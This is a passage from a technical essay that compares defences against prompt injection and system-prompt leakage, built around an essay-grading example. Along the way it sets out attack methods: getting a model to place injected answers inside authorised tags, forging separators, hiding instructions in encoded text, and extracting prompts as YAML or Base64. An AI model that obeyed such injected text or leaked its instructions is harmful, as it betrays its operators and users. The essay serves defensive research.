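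However, each version faced a different attack, and the defence's designers wrote each attack from a single template. A better template could easily widen or narrow a gap of ten percentage points. The ablation also has no version with ordinary random strings in place of the HMAC tags, so it measures the value of unpredictable markers and not of HMAC in particular.

### Guessing the tag, or asking the model to use it

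The tags in the paper's example have eight hexadecimal characters. Each character carries four bits, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible tags, and a single guess has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. An attacker can put many guesses into one document. With a thousand of them, the chance is about 1 in 4.3 million. Because the tags change with every query, he learns nothing from a failure. Even if he submitted a million documents with a thousand guesses each, his chance of matching a given tag at least once would be

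1 − (1 − 1000/2³²)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.21.

An operator could make the odds of a correct guess negligible by doubling the length of the tags. Even a correct guess wouldn't guarantee success, because the parser reads the model's output and not the attacker's document. The guess would only help the attacker write a more convincing false boundary.

But the attacker doesn't need to guess the tags, because the model has them in its context and writes the authorised pair in every answer that follows the policy. The attacker only has to get the model to put his content between them, and he can refer to that section without knowing the tag. The adaptive attack on Llama 3 worked this way, and the parser passed on the attacker's answer because it had a valid tag around it.

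Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, tried the same approach on newer models, GPT-5-Chat and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In their attacks, they told the model to copy the injected answer into the authorised section even if it had detected the injection. On question answering, the attacks succeeded in roughly a fifth to a half of attempts, depending on the attack and the model. For planted web addresses, one of the attacks rarely worked on GPT-5-Chat but succeeded about two times in five on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Weng and colleagues were promoting a rival system, so they had a reason to look hard for failures, but an attacker would also look hard for them. They report one case in which FATH stopped an agent from acting on a calendar request hidden in a review of a car-rental firm.

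Wang and colleagues acknowledged that FATH relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, and expected improvements in that ability to help. These results count against that expectation. GPT-5-Chat follows instructions much better than GPT-3.5, yet FATH failed on it more often. This suggests that a model that carefully follows the operator's formatting rules may also carefully follow an attacker's changes to them. It doesn't show that better models are worse at FATH, because the attacks were different.

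FATH has a further limit that none of these experiments tested. In the benchmark, the user and the attacker wanted different things, so a model that followed the policy would write two answers and the parser could discard the unauthorised one. In the essay grader, the board and the candidate both want a mark out of 20. If the sentence asking for full marks persuades the model to raise the mark from 13 to 17, the model writes 17 in the authorised section, and the parser returns it because there is no separate unauthorised answer to discard.

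### Random delimiters and polymorphic prompts

A lighter defence drops the sorting and the parser, and encloses untrusted text in strings that the attacker can't predict. It did badly in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Even the strongest stock attack, which didn't imitate the strings, succeeded on Llama 3 in 62, 93 and 69 per cent of cases, about as often as with no defence. The adaptive attack used made-up random strings as a boundary, and succeeded on GPT-3.5 in 69, 100 and 96 per cent of cases even though they didn't match the real ones.

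An exact check would have rejected every one of those boundaries. The models seem to have responded to text that looked like a boundary, whether or not the string was right. This fits what Ye and colleagues found about role tags.

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, a different group from the one behind FATH, developed the idea into polymorphic prompt assembly. For every request, the software picks a pair of separators at random from a list, puts them around the user's input, and names them in the system prompt. If the attacker knows the list but not the choice, his chance of success is

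P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p,

where n is the number of separators and p is the average chance that an attack succeeds after a wrong guess. The first term is the chance of a lucky guess, which the formula treats as certain success. The final list had 84 separators with an average p of at most 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, P is about 6.1 per cent, and guessing accounts for only 1.2 points of it. A longer list would shrink those 1.2 points, but P can never fall below p, the rate at which the model gives way to an attacker who has guessed wrong.

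The formula also allows for only one guess per attempt. The list is public, so an attacker could paste all 84 closing separators into his text and be sure of including the right one. Experiments are needed to test whether a model would mistake so many markers for a real boundary.

Most of the design work went into reducing p. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues started with 100 separators, kept the 20 that resisted attacks best, and had a language model produce variations on them over several rounds. Long rows of ordinary symbols with words such as "BEGIN" worked best, and emoji separators never got below 10 per cent. A separator helps when the model detects it and interprets its purpose correctly, so these improvements have nothing to do with secrecy.

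The wording around the separators mattered even more. With the same list on GPT-3.5, five versions of the system prompt gave attack success rates from 21 to 95 per cent. The best version stated plainly where the input began and ended, told the model to ignore instructions inside it, and repeated the task in capitals. The worst version used equally unpredictable separators but declared a "valid input zone" and a "code red" for external commands.

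The main test used the best separators and wording, with 6,000 attempted attacks on each model. The attacks succeeded 1.83 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.92 per cent on GPT-4, 4.28 per cent on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.17 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B. On Llama, attacks that asked the model to play a role succeeded 33 per cent of the time. The agent's only task was to summarise text, and the paper leaves adaptive attacks to future work.

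### A later test with fresh separators

A fixed list of separators has another weakness, because an attacker who sees one in a model's answer can keep using it until the software picks it again. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) therefore generate a new pair for every request. Their software hashes the time, a session number and a random value with SHA-256, and puts 24 characters of the result into a long marker that contains the word "BEGIN" or "END". Liu also worked on the original method, so this later test is not independent.

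On Llama 3.3 70B, an attack that used disguised spelling and an urgent tone succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts against the fixed list and still succeeded in 38 of 100 against fresh separators. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same attack succeeded 45 times against the list and 38 times against fresh separators, a difference that could be due to chance.

Fresh separators are supposed to stop an attacker from reusing a leaked one, but this can't explain the fall from 88 successful attacks to 38 on Llama. Dorzhiev and Liu observed no leaks in any of these runs, and the attack text was the same each time. The new separators also looked different from those on the list, as they all had the long, labelled form that had worked best in the earlier study. This may well have made the difference. Testing a fixed separator of the same form would have shown whether it did, but the experiment didn't include one.

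These figures also depend heavily on the exact attack, so a low one can badly understate the risk. In the original study, attacks that split an instruction into pieces succeeded 1.6 per cent of the time on Llama 3.3 70B. Dorzhiev and Liu tried one such attack on the same model with the fixed list, and it succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts. Fresh separators reduced that to 4.

Dorzhiev and Liu recommend replacing the plain hash with HMAC and a secret key. This would stop someone who had learned the time, session number and random value from recomputing a separator. But anyone who can read a log of the full prompt can still see the separator, and the model would treat the new marker much as it treated the old one. Dorzhiev and Liu say that HMAC would not change the attacks they tested.

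### When the model reveals the marker

Every scheme of this kind puts its secret in the model's context, and the model can repeat what is there. Dorzhiev and Liu tested two attacks, running each 30 times against separators from a fixed list and 30 times against fresh ones. The first attack imitated the boundary markers to get the model to repeat the real ones. It exposed a separator in 47 per cent of runs with the fixed list and in none with fresh separators. The second asked the model to repeat the boundary, and it exposed the separator in every run with both types.

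Some tools put a random "canary" word in the system prompt and raise an alarm if it appears in an answer, since that would mean the prompt had leaked. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested the default canary checks in two such tools, Vigil and Rebuff, and neither detected any of the leaks. The model had recited its instructions but left out the canary word, perhaps because it didn't treat the word as one of its instructions. The paper suggests searching the answer for the instructions themselves instead. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined two detectors that hide a secret test signal, and determined attackers bypassed both.

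Changing the marker with every request limits the harm from a leak. If the essay grader's software generates new tags for each essay, a candidate who gets the model to recite its tags while discussing his grade learns nothing that will help with the next essay. An agent is more exposed, because it may read many web pages and call many tools during one request. If the tags stay the same throughout, instructions on an early page could lead the agent to visit a web address that contains a tag. The attacker's server would receive the tag and could send back a page that uses it correctly. To prevent this, the software would need to issue new tags after every tool call or check outgoing messages for the current ones.

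## Encoding untrusted text so that the model reads it as data

Secret tags mark only where untrusted text begins and ends. Another approach changes the text itself, so that every line looks different from the operator's instructions. Microsoft researchers Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) named this approach Spotlighting and tested three versions of it in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. In each version, software marks or rewrites the untrusted text, and the system prompt describes the change and tells the model not to obey anything written that way.

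### Three ways to mark an essay

In case (a), the candidate's essay contains a plain sentence asking for full marks. Delimiting, the mildest version of Spotlighting, puts symbols such as << and >> around the essay and leaves the sentence as it is. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, attacks on a summarising task succeeded about 60 per cent of the time with no defence. A warning in the system prompt made little difference, but adding delimiters to the warning halved the rate. Hines and colleagues advise against relying on delimiters, because an attacker who learns the symbols can type them too. The benefit also varies by model. *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested special tokens around retrieved text on Qwen2-7B, a small open model. A bare injected instruction succeeded 94 per cent of the time with the tokens and 92 per cent with no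 defence.

Marking, or "datamarking", replaces every space with a symbol, so that "full marks" becomes "full^marks". With marking, attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time when the model was summarising a document and 8 per cent when it was answering questions about one. On GPT-4, the rate for questions was 1 per cent. Marking did not lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four standard language tests.

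The candidate could evade this by writing "givethisessayfullmarks", which has no spaces to replace. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend putting the marks at random positions and choosing a new mark for each request. A random mark is hard to guess, but as with random separators, the model may still obey an attacker who guesses wrong.

Encoding rewrites the whole essay, usually in Base64, where "full marks" becomes "ZnVsbCBtYXJrcw==". The system prompt tells the model to decode the text and continue its task. With encoding, attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded in none of the summaries and 1.8 per cent of the question-answering attempts. Hines and colleagues consider this the most effective version and recommend it for the most capable models.

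However, the same paper found that Base64 made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks. A model that has trouble reading a document will also have trouble reading a command hidden in it, so some of the attacks may have failed only because the model couldn't understand them. GPT-4 performed well with Base64 on most tasks, so it would have been a better test of the defence.

The attacks were also simple. All 1,000 test documents contained variations on one command to forget earlier instructions and reply with a single keyword. An attack counted as successful only if the keyword completely replaced the answer. By that standard, a sentence that raised the essay grader's score from 13 to 17 would probably count as a failed attack, because the grader would still have graded the essay.

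### Why encoded text can still carry an instruction

Base64 needs no key, and GNU's *basenc*, a standard command-line program, can encode and decode it. The grader has to decode the essay to mark it, and in doing so also recovers the essay's request for full marks. A candidate who knows about the defence can exploit this, for example by adding a line about what graders should do "after decoding".

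Models may well act on the text they decode. The blog post *LLMs Understand Base64* tentatively suggests that models follow Base64 instructions by default, much as they answer a question in French without translating it first.

Some encodings let an attacker write text that becomes readable when encoded. ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. If a candidate writes "shyy znexf", the board's own software will turn it into "full marks". Hines and colleagues raise this problem and prefer Base64 because the attacker can't choose what the encoded text will look like. They call Base64 a one-way transformation, though it is not one-way in the cryptographic sense of a function that nobody can feasibly reverse.

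Even that is slightly too strong, because an attacker can choose bytes that Base64 will turn into the letters he wants. Base64 encodes every three bytes as four characters, and any four characters of its alphabet correspond to some three bytes. The attack would be clumsy, since the bytes he needs will often not be valid text and the result can't contain spaces. He has little reason to try it when he can write an ordinary sentence and the model will decode it.

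Any protection must therefore come from how the model responds to unusual-looking input. Hines and colleagues suggest that transforming the text may move it to a different region of the model's internal representations, away from the instructions, but they say they don't clearly understand why Spotlighting helps. Their guess is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that a text's style strongly affects whether a model represents it as coming from the user, since Base64 looks nothing like a user's request. If so, the effect might weaken in a model that writes out the decoded essay before grading it, because the injected sentence would then appear in the context in plain English.

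### Combining answers from several encodings

Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings*, tried to keep the security of Base64 without the loss of quality. Their method gives the model the same task three times, with the external text in plain form, in Base64 and in a Caesar cipher, which here shifts each letter three places along the alphabet. If the task is to choose a label, the software adds up the probabilities that the model gives each label i in the three runs and picks the highest total:

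ŷ = arg maxᵢ (p₁ᵢ + p₂ᵢ + p₃ᵢ).

If the task requires a free-text answer, the model receives a fourth prompt containing the three answers, presented as the work of three different people, and an instruction to give a final answer.

These are the results for GPT-4o on nine ordinary tasks with no attack present. Each task has its own scale, and higher is better.

| Task | No defence | Base64 | Caesar | Mixture |
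|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic multiple choice (MMLU) | 79.9 | 64.9 | 48.5 | 75.5 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 43.1 | 37.4 | 41.7 | 42.2 |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 92.3 | 75.0 | 79.6 | 88.6 |
| Maths in five languages (MGSM) | 53.1 | 5.2 | 14.2 | 52.0 |
| Summarising chats (SamSum) | 41.3 | 35.9 | 28.2 | 39.2 |
| English–German translation (WMT) | 49.6 | 14.1 | 7.3 | 44.9 |
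| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 91.7 | 72.8 | 91.9 | 92.1 |
| Detecting harmful text (WildGuard) | 80.8 | 58.2 | 77.3 | 82.0 |
| General-knowledge questions (WebQ) | 29.7 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 25.3 |

Base64 reduced performance most in maths and translation, probably because these tasks depend on the exact text. A reader can miss a few words of a film review and still tell whether the critic liked it, but misreading one digit of a sum gives the wrong answer. The prompts included an instruction to reply to encoded text with only the answer. This may have made the results worse, because the model couldn't write out the decoded problem before solving it.

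For security, Zhang and colleagues used 50 types of attack from BIPIA, an existing benchmark. These are the attack success rates on GPT-4o:

| Text containing the attack | No defence | Base64 | Caesar | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 12.0% | 1.9% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Tables | 36.8% | 1.4% | 11.1% | 1.0% |
| News articles | 26.0% | 5.7% | 12.0% | 1.0% |
| Code | 7.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On GPT-4o, the mixture was at least as secure as Base64 and much more useful. It was less secure than Base64 on Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model, where attacks on emails, tables and articles succeeded 5.3, 8.2 and 7.8 per cent of the time with the mixture, compared with 1.5, 1.0 and 5.7 per cent with Base64 alone. This may be because the model still reads the attacker's sentence in plain text in one of the mixture's three runs.

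GPT-4o solved 5.2 per cent of the maths problems in Base64 and 14.2 per cent in the Caesar cipher, so the two encoded runs together solved at most 19.4 per cent. The mixture solved 52 per cent. On roughly a third of all the problems, then, the final step seems to have accepted the plain run's answer when both encoded runs were wrong. This improves accuracy, but if an injection had corrupted the plain run, the final step might have accepted that answer too. The attack tests didn't include maths, so they can't show how often this would happen.

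A similar trade-off applies to labels. Suppose the essay grader only decides between pass and fail, and the injected sentence makes the plain run certain that a failing essay should pass. If each encoded run gives "fail" a probability of q, then "fail" wins only if

2q > 1 + 2(1 − q),

which means that q must be above 0.75. The encoded runs can outvote the plain one only when the model reads encoded text well enough to be fairly sure of its answer.

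An attacker who knew the method could also target the fourth prompt, for instance by getting the plain run to add a note that the other two people had misread the question. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks and didn't test this. Their method also costs 3.46 times as much to run as no defence, compared with 1.31 times for Base64 alone, although its three runs can be done in parallel.

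### What real encryption would do

Suppose the board encrypted each essay with a modern cipher and didn't give the model the key. The model couldn't feasibly tell the encrypted essay from random characters, so the mark could depend on the essay's length but not on its content. This would stop the request for full marks from working, but it would also stop the model from grading the essay.

If the board's software decrypts the essay first, the model receives the same text as it would have without encryption, including the injected sentence. If the model is given the key and a decryption tool instead, the sentence still enters its context, only later. Encryption would still protect the essay from someone who broke into the board's storage, but here the attacker is the candidate who wrote it.

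The Caesar cipher is technically encryption, with the size of the shift as its key, but there are only 25 possible shifts. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues used names the cipher without giving the shift, so the defence is usable only because the cipher is weak enough for the model to break.

### Newer models and adaptive attackers

Several groups have since tested the marking and delimiter versions of Spotlighting, but not the Base64 version, against attackers who adapt to it. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) inserted a special token after every eight characters of retrieved text and used three automated methods to write attacks meant to make the model leak a user's passport number.

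On an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, attacks written against the undefended model succeeded 82 to 98 per cent of the time without marking and at most 3 per cent with it. But for two of the three methods, the model returned an empty response in 44 and 68 per cent of cases, so part of the gain came from the model not answering. The model summarised ordinary emails as well as it did without marking.

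Marking did much worse on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Attacks written without knowledge of the defence succeeded 13, 18 and 75 per cent of the time, depending on the method. When the attack programs could refine their attempts against the defended model, they succeeded 65 to 82 per cent of the time, and one method needed only about 1,000 queries to reach 82 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the attacks on the older model used email and those on the newer one used a calendar.

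Shi and colleagues found that marking works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected command, which makes the model less likely to act on it. They expect marking to work poorly in languages such as Chinese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word. Their explanation would also account for the worse results on Gemini 2.0, if the newer model is better at reading broken-up text, but they didn't test this.

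Human attackers have also beaten marking. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which teams sent emails to a simulated assistant to make it send a message without permission. The organisers told the teams how each defence worked but kept the exact markers secret. Their version of Spotlighting put random delimiters around the emails and replaced the spaces with a random string. At the level where the assistant also had to leak a profit forecast from another email, 53 per cent of the teams that tried to beat Spotlighting on GPT-4o-mini eventually succeeded. Teams could try as often as they liked, so this figure is not the success rate of individual attacks. On Phi-3, a smaller model, almost no attack got past Spotlighting when the assistant had many emails to read, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't properly process the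 marked text.

Delimiters fared worst. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, fixed sets of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an automated search tailored to the defence succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The near-zero rates for Base64 also come from fixed sets of attacks, so they do not measure its resistance to tailored ones. A tailored attack on Base64 could be harder to find, because it would have to work after decoding. All these models are now well behind the best available. Microsoft (2025) lists Spotlighting as one layer of its own defences, alongside hardened system prompts and tools that detect attacks.

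## Encrypting and hiding system prompts

Encoding the untrusted text leaves the operator's own instructions readable, and many operators want to keep those secret. The examination board, for example, does not want candidates to know that answering a counter-argument earns two marks, because they could add a superficial paragraph just to get them. Someone might obtain the prompt from storage, in transit to the model, while the model is processing it, or from the model's answers. Encryption can protect it everywhere except in the answers, which the user has to be able to read.

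### Storage, transit and computation

Encrypting stored prompts prevents a thief who copies a disk or a backup, but not the key, from reading them. Encrypting the connection, as is standard for web traffic, does the same for anyone listening on the network between the board and the hosting company. The company's servers then decrypt the prompt, so its staff may still be able to read it. Neither measure affects case (a), in which the essay asks for full marks, or case (d), in which the candidate asks the model to repeat its instructions, because the model works on the decrypted text.

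Homomorphic encryption lets the company compute on text that it can't read. Suppose the board wants the company to work out 2x + y for x = 3 and y = 5 without learning either number. The board multiplies both by a secret key, 7, and sends 21 and 35. The company computes 2 × 21 + 35 = 77, and the board divides by 7 to get 11, the right answer. This toy scheme is insecure, partly because it reveals the ratio of the two numbers. Real schemes hide the numbers with random noise and let the company multiply encrypted numbers by each other. Language models mostly add and multiply, and polynomials can approximate their other operations.

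The defining property of such a scheme is

Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x),

where x is the input, f is the computation, and Enc, Eval and Dec stand for encrypting, computing on the encrypted data and decrypting. Some schemes meet it only up to a small rounding error. In the essay grader, f is the model and x is everything it reads, including the sentence asking for full marks. If that sentence raises the mark from 13 to 17 on plain text, the board will decrypt a 17. If the model would have recited the criteria to a candidate who asked, the board's software will decrypt the recital and show it to him. A scheme that prevented either outcome would be computing the wrong function.

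Homomorphic encryption may not even stop the tampering in case (c). Many schemes encrypt with a public key, so someone at the hosting company could encrypt a line that favours one school and add it to the prompt without being able to read the rest. Homomorphic encryption is also too slow for everyday use with large language models, because encrypted data typically takes the form of polynomials with thousands of coefficients, and each step needs far more computation than it would on plain numbers.

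A trusted execution environment needs much less computation. The processor sets aside memory that even the machine's owner can't read, and encrypts data before it leaves the protected area. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes it and signs the digest with a key built into the chip. The board's software compares this signed digest, called an attestation, with the digest of the program it expects, and releases the key that decrypts the evaluation prompt only if the two match. Nvidia has supported this on its data-centre processors since the H100, so the method is practical for large models.

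This keeps out the hosting company's staff, unless they can break the hardware. It also prevents the tampering in case (c), provided that the board authenticates the prompt it sends and the attested program checks it. Attestation has a further use in grading, where it can show outsiders which program marked an essay. But the protected program is the same model and it processes the same tokens in plain text, so cases (a) and (d) turn out as before. (The method called Encrypted Prompt, despite its name, is mainly about an agent's permissions.)

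### Leaks through the answers

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, measured how often deployed products leak their system prompts. They collected extraction queries from public security communities and sent each one ten times to 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms. If the developer didn't confirm a leak, they counted it only when at least seven of the ten answers agreed and two researchers accepted it. They found that 1,064 applications, or 89 per cent, leaked their prompts. The true figure may be a little lower, because a model that repeatedly invented the same plausible prompt could also pass the check.

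Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, and 1.6 per cent contained credentials. One popular travel planner's prompt included the access key for a mapping service.

About 52 per cent of the leaking applications, or some 553, had a rule against revealing their instructions. Yang and colleagues conclude that such rules offer limited protection. That depends on how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak also had a rule, and nobody outside could see their prompts. But even if all 136 had one, the leak rate among applications with a rule would still be 553 / (553 + 136), or 80 per cent.

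Other studies report better results for these rules. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as effective. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that a plain rule sharply weakened every attack it tested, but acknowledges that none of those attacks was designed to get past a defence. These findings are also compatible with the less favourable ones, because a rule can block most individual queries while nearly every application still leaks its prompt to someone who runs through a varied list of queries ten times.

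To find the reason, Yang and colleagues also examined the models' attention mechanism, which assigns weights to earlier tokens as the model produces each new one. In successful attacks, the weight shifted from the protective rule to the attacker's query during the first part of the answer. Weights grow exponentially with raw scores, so a token that scores two points higher than another gets more than seven times its weight. A query that scores slightly higher than the rule can therefore take much of the weight away from it.

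*Just Ask* (2026), which tested commercial models through their public interfaces, found a smaller benefit from such rules. The best version, which told the model about all the known types of attack, reduced extraction by 18.4 per cent. The paper calls this the practical upper limit for defences written into the prompt, which seems too strong because it tried only a few wordings. *PSM* (2025) automates the search for better wordings by having a language model revise the prompt, while requiring that the prompt still do its job.

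Operators can also filter the queries a model receives and the answers it returns. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) proposes a classifier that checks each query for extraction attempts. An output filter can block answers that repeat part of the prompt, but a translated or encoded answer may share no run of words with the prompt. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) tested a filter that looked for matching runs of five words and judged this kind of filter insufficient. It concluded that "prompts are not secrets" and predicted that query classifiers would make extraction harder but would not stop an attacker with enough resources.

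A system prompt can leak without an attack. *PromptKeeper* (2024) points out that a harmless question, such as what the assistant can help with, may reveal much of the prompt because the prompt describes the assistant's role. Similarly, the essay grader has to reveal something about the criteria when it explains to an honest candidate why he lost two marks.

### Requests for another format

Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, tested whether a model that refuses to reveal its instructions will still rewrite them in another format. They wrote 80 system prompts containing secrets such as access keys, and kept the 46 whose secrets the models protected when asked directly. They then requested the prompts in formats ranging from Base64 and Morse code to those used for configuration and log files. A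 separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether each answer revealed any part of the prompt.

They also tried a remedy. Before deployment, GPT-OSS-120B rewrote each prompt's loose request for confidentiality as explicit rules. These forbid the model to reveal the secret, any part of it or anything that would help to reconstruct it, and give confidentiality priority over whatever the user asks for. These are the shares of prompts that leaked in YAML, a format for configuration files, and in Base64:

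| Model | YAML, original | YAML, hardened | Base64, original | Base64, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 63% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 85% | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% | 54% | 9% | 4% |
| Mistral Small | 66% | 24% | 21% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 77% | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| Granite 4.0 | 50% | 29% | 26% | 0% |

The abstract reports success rates above 70 per cent for structured formats, but only four of the seven models exceeded that figure with YAML. The percentages for the last three models also imply that each was tested with about 30 prompts, not 46.

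Sahu and colleagues think that models mistake these requests for routine formatting work, which would explain why asking for a configuration file works much better than asking for encoded text. Base64 may also look safer than it is, because the judge had to recognise leaks in encoded text and may have missed some. Sahu and colleagues note that random separators wouldn't stop either kind of request, since the prompt is still in the model's context.

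The hardening clearly reduced leaks and takes almost no effort to apply. But GPT-4.1-mini still leaked most of its prompts in YAML, and three of the letter-based encodings worked slightly more often on Llama 3 after hardening. The same model wrote the new rules and judged the leaks, and the study doesn't report whether the hardened prompts still worked for their ordinary tasks. No one adapted the requests to the new rules. Sahu and colleagues saw success rates change substantially when they added a single word to a request, so an attacker who kept rewording would probably do better than the rates in the table.

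### Prompts that work but can't be read

If a model can't be trusted to keep its prompt secret, the operator might give it a prompt that is useless to anyone who extracts it. Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, which they later published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, search for a replacement s′ that makes the model answer as it would under the original prompt s:

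minimise over s′ the sum Σ ℓ(s, s′, u) over all u in U.

Here U is a sample of user queries, and ℓ measures how differently the model answers query u under the two prompts. Its two parts are the cross-entropy, which is large when the replacement makes the original answer's tokens unlikely, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token under each prompt.

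In one version, the replacement consists of ordinary tokens. A program starts with ten random tokens and repeatedly swaps them for others that lower the total. This produced gibberish that contained revealing words. The replacement for a prompt that asked for robot-like answers, for example, included the phrase "Use robotic behavior". When Pape and colleagues added a penalty for readable text, the replacement became harder to understand but also worked less well.

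Their preferred version uses embedding vectors instead of tokens. An operator with access to the model can supply these vectors directly, and they need not match any token in the vocabulary, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust them gradually. On Llama 3.1 8B, Pape and colleagues used 640 queries to find each replacement and 160 to test it.

To measure what the replacement preserved, Pape and colleagues compared answers on eight similarity scales. On one scale, for a question-answering task with a set style of speech, answers under the replacement scored 0.82 against answers under the original, compared with 0.73 when the hidden part of the prompt was left blank. Two batches of answers from the original prompt scored only 0.80 against each other. The replacement probably scored higher than this because of how the results were selected. For the token version, they reported the best value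 each scale reached at any point in the search, which inflates the replacement's scores, and they seem to have done the same here.

To test for leakage, Pape and colleagues ran 105 known extraction queries. They counted an exact match if every sentence of the prompt appeared in the answer, and an approximate match if at least 90 per cent of its tokens appeared in order. A plain prompt for pirate speech produced about 16 exact matches and 27 approximate ones, while the replacements produced none of either kind. When they lowered the threshold to 50 per cent, they found one match, caused by the word "poetic", and dismissed it after reading the answer.

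These measures test whether the prompt's wording leaks, which may not be what matters. The style instructions were very short, such as "Reply with a pirate accent." In one of the paper's examples, the model with the hidden prompt answers an extraction query in pirate speech, so anyone reading the answer can tell what the prompt asked for. The whole approach has this limit, because a replacement that preserves the model's behaviour also preserves whatever people can infer from that behaviour. A candidate who could submit two practice essays, one with a reply to a counter-argument and one without, might discover the two marks without extracting any of the prompt.

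Pape and colleagues also gave attackers the model and the replacement vectors. Matching each vector to the nearest real token recovered almost nothing. A stronger attack, which searched for readable text with the same effect, recovered fragments such as "pirate accent". They call this scenario very unrealistic, and it is for an outside user. But the company hosting the essay grader would normally have both the model and the vectors, because it needs them to run the grader. It could also reuse the vectors on the same model without understanding them.

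*ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2025) also replaces the prompt with optimised vectors. According to *Just Ask*, the method makes 50 passes over a set of representative queries, and needs the model's parameters and a way to insert vectors as the system prompt. *ProxyPrompt* counts semantic matches as well as exact and approximate ones. This is an improvement because a paraphrase of the marking criteria would be as useful to a candidate as the original.

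Most customers of commercial models cannot use either method because they lack the necessary access. As *Just Ask* explains, the usual interfaces accept only text, so the provider would have to build the protection into its own service. The board could build it in without the provider only if it held the model's parameters.

These defences may also impair real prompts more than short ones. Yang and colleagues tested such defences on a benchmark of prompts from actual applications, and report that the defences resisted extraction well but made the applications less usable. Pape and colleagues found no such loss when they obfuscated one longer prompt, for a chatbot that plays an anime character. Yang and colleagues were proposing a competing defence, which keeps the prompt readable and adds optimised vectors after the rule against disclosure to draw the model's attention back to that rule.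 They report that it resists leaks as well as the other methods do, with average usability more than 33 per cent higher.

None of this protects the essay grader in case (a). The essay still arrives as ordinary text, and the replacement prompt is designed to make the model respond to it as before. The replacement could even make the grader more vulnerable, because the search preserves the model's behaviour only on the sample queries. If the original prompt has a rule about ignoring commands in essays and no sample essay contains a command, the search doesn't ensure that the replacement keeps that rule.

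### Whether a secret prompt is harder to attack

Operators sometimes hope that hiding a prompt will also make injection harder. It can to some extent, because an attacker who doesn't know the prompt must guess the names of the agent's tools, the layout of the operator's notices and the rules to get round. Yang and colleagues found that 0.8 per cent of leaked prompts exposed sensitive internal instructions, mostly rules against jailbreaks and injection. An attacker who knows these rules could design an attack that avoids each one. They also cite a published vulnerability in Windsurf, a coding agent, that let attackers use information from a leaked prompt to misuse a tool for reading web addresses and steal configuration files.

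The Windsurf case shows that a leaked prompt was useful, but it doesn't show how much harder the attack would have been without it. Measuring the difference would require giving the prompt to one group of attackers and withholding it from another. Indirect evidence suggests that the difference is often small. About half of the LLMail-Inject teams that attacked Spotlighting on GPT-4o-mini succeeded at one level without knowing the exact markers, and attacks on random separators succeeded with made-up boundaries.

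In the essay grader, the candidate in case (a) needs to know only that a model will mark his essay, which everybody knows. Keeping the prompt secret hides the details from him, such as which phrases the criteria reward. The value of secrecy also depends on how often an attacker can try. An attacker who can submit a thousand variations and see the results doesn't need the prompt, because he can learn from the results what works. An examination candidate gets one attempt and sees the mark weeks later, so knowing the criteria would give him a real advantage.

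Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cryptographic system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. A key works well as the secret because it is random, its owner can replace it in minutes, and anyone can calculate how long it would take to guess. A system prompt is less suitable because it is ordinary prose that the model uses in every answer, replacing it means rewriting and retesting the product, and nobody can calculate the chance that the next question will extract it.

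A prompt that many people can question is also only as secret as its luckiest questioner allows. Suppose that 3,000 candidates each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of extracting the criteria. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95,

and he can then tell the others.

Hiding the prompt is still worthwhile when it takes little effort, but the board should design the grader as though the prompt were public. The travel planner's developer could have kept the mapping key in the software that calls the service, where the model never sees it. The board can mark essays with one model and let candidates talk to another, which receives the mark and some approved feedback but not the criteria. A candidate who extracts everything in the second model's context learns only what the board had already decided to tell him. To test resistance to injection,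 the board can give its testers the complete evaluation prompt and see whether they can raise a mark. If they can, hiding the prompt was only delaying the attack.

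## Protecting the prompts and test items used in evaluation

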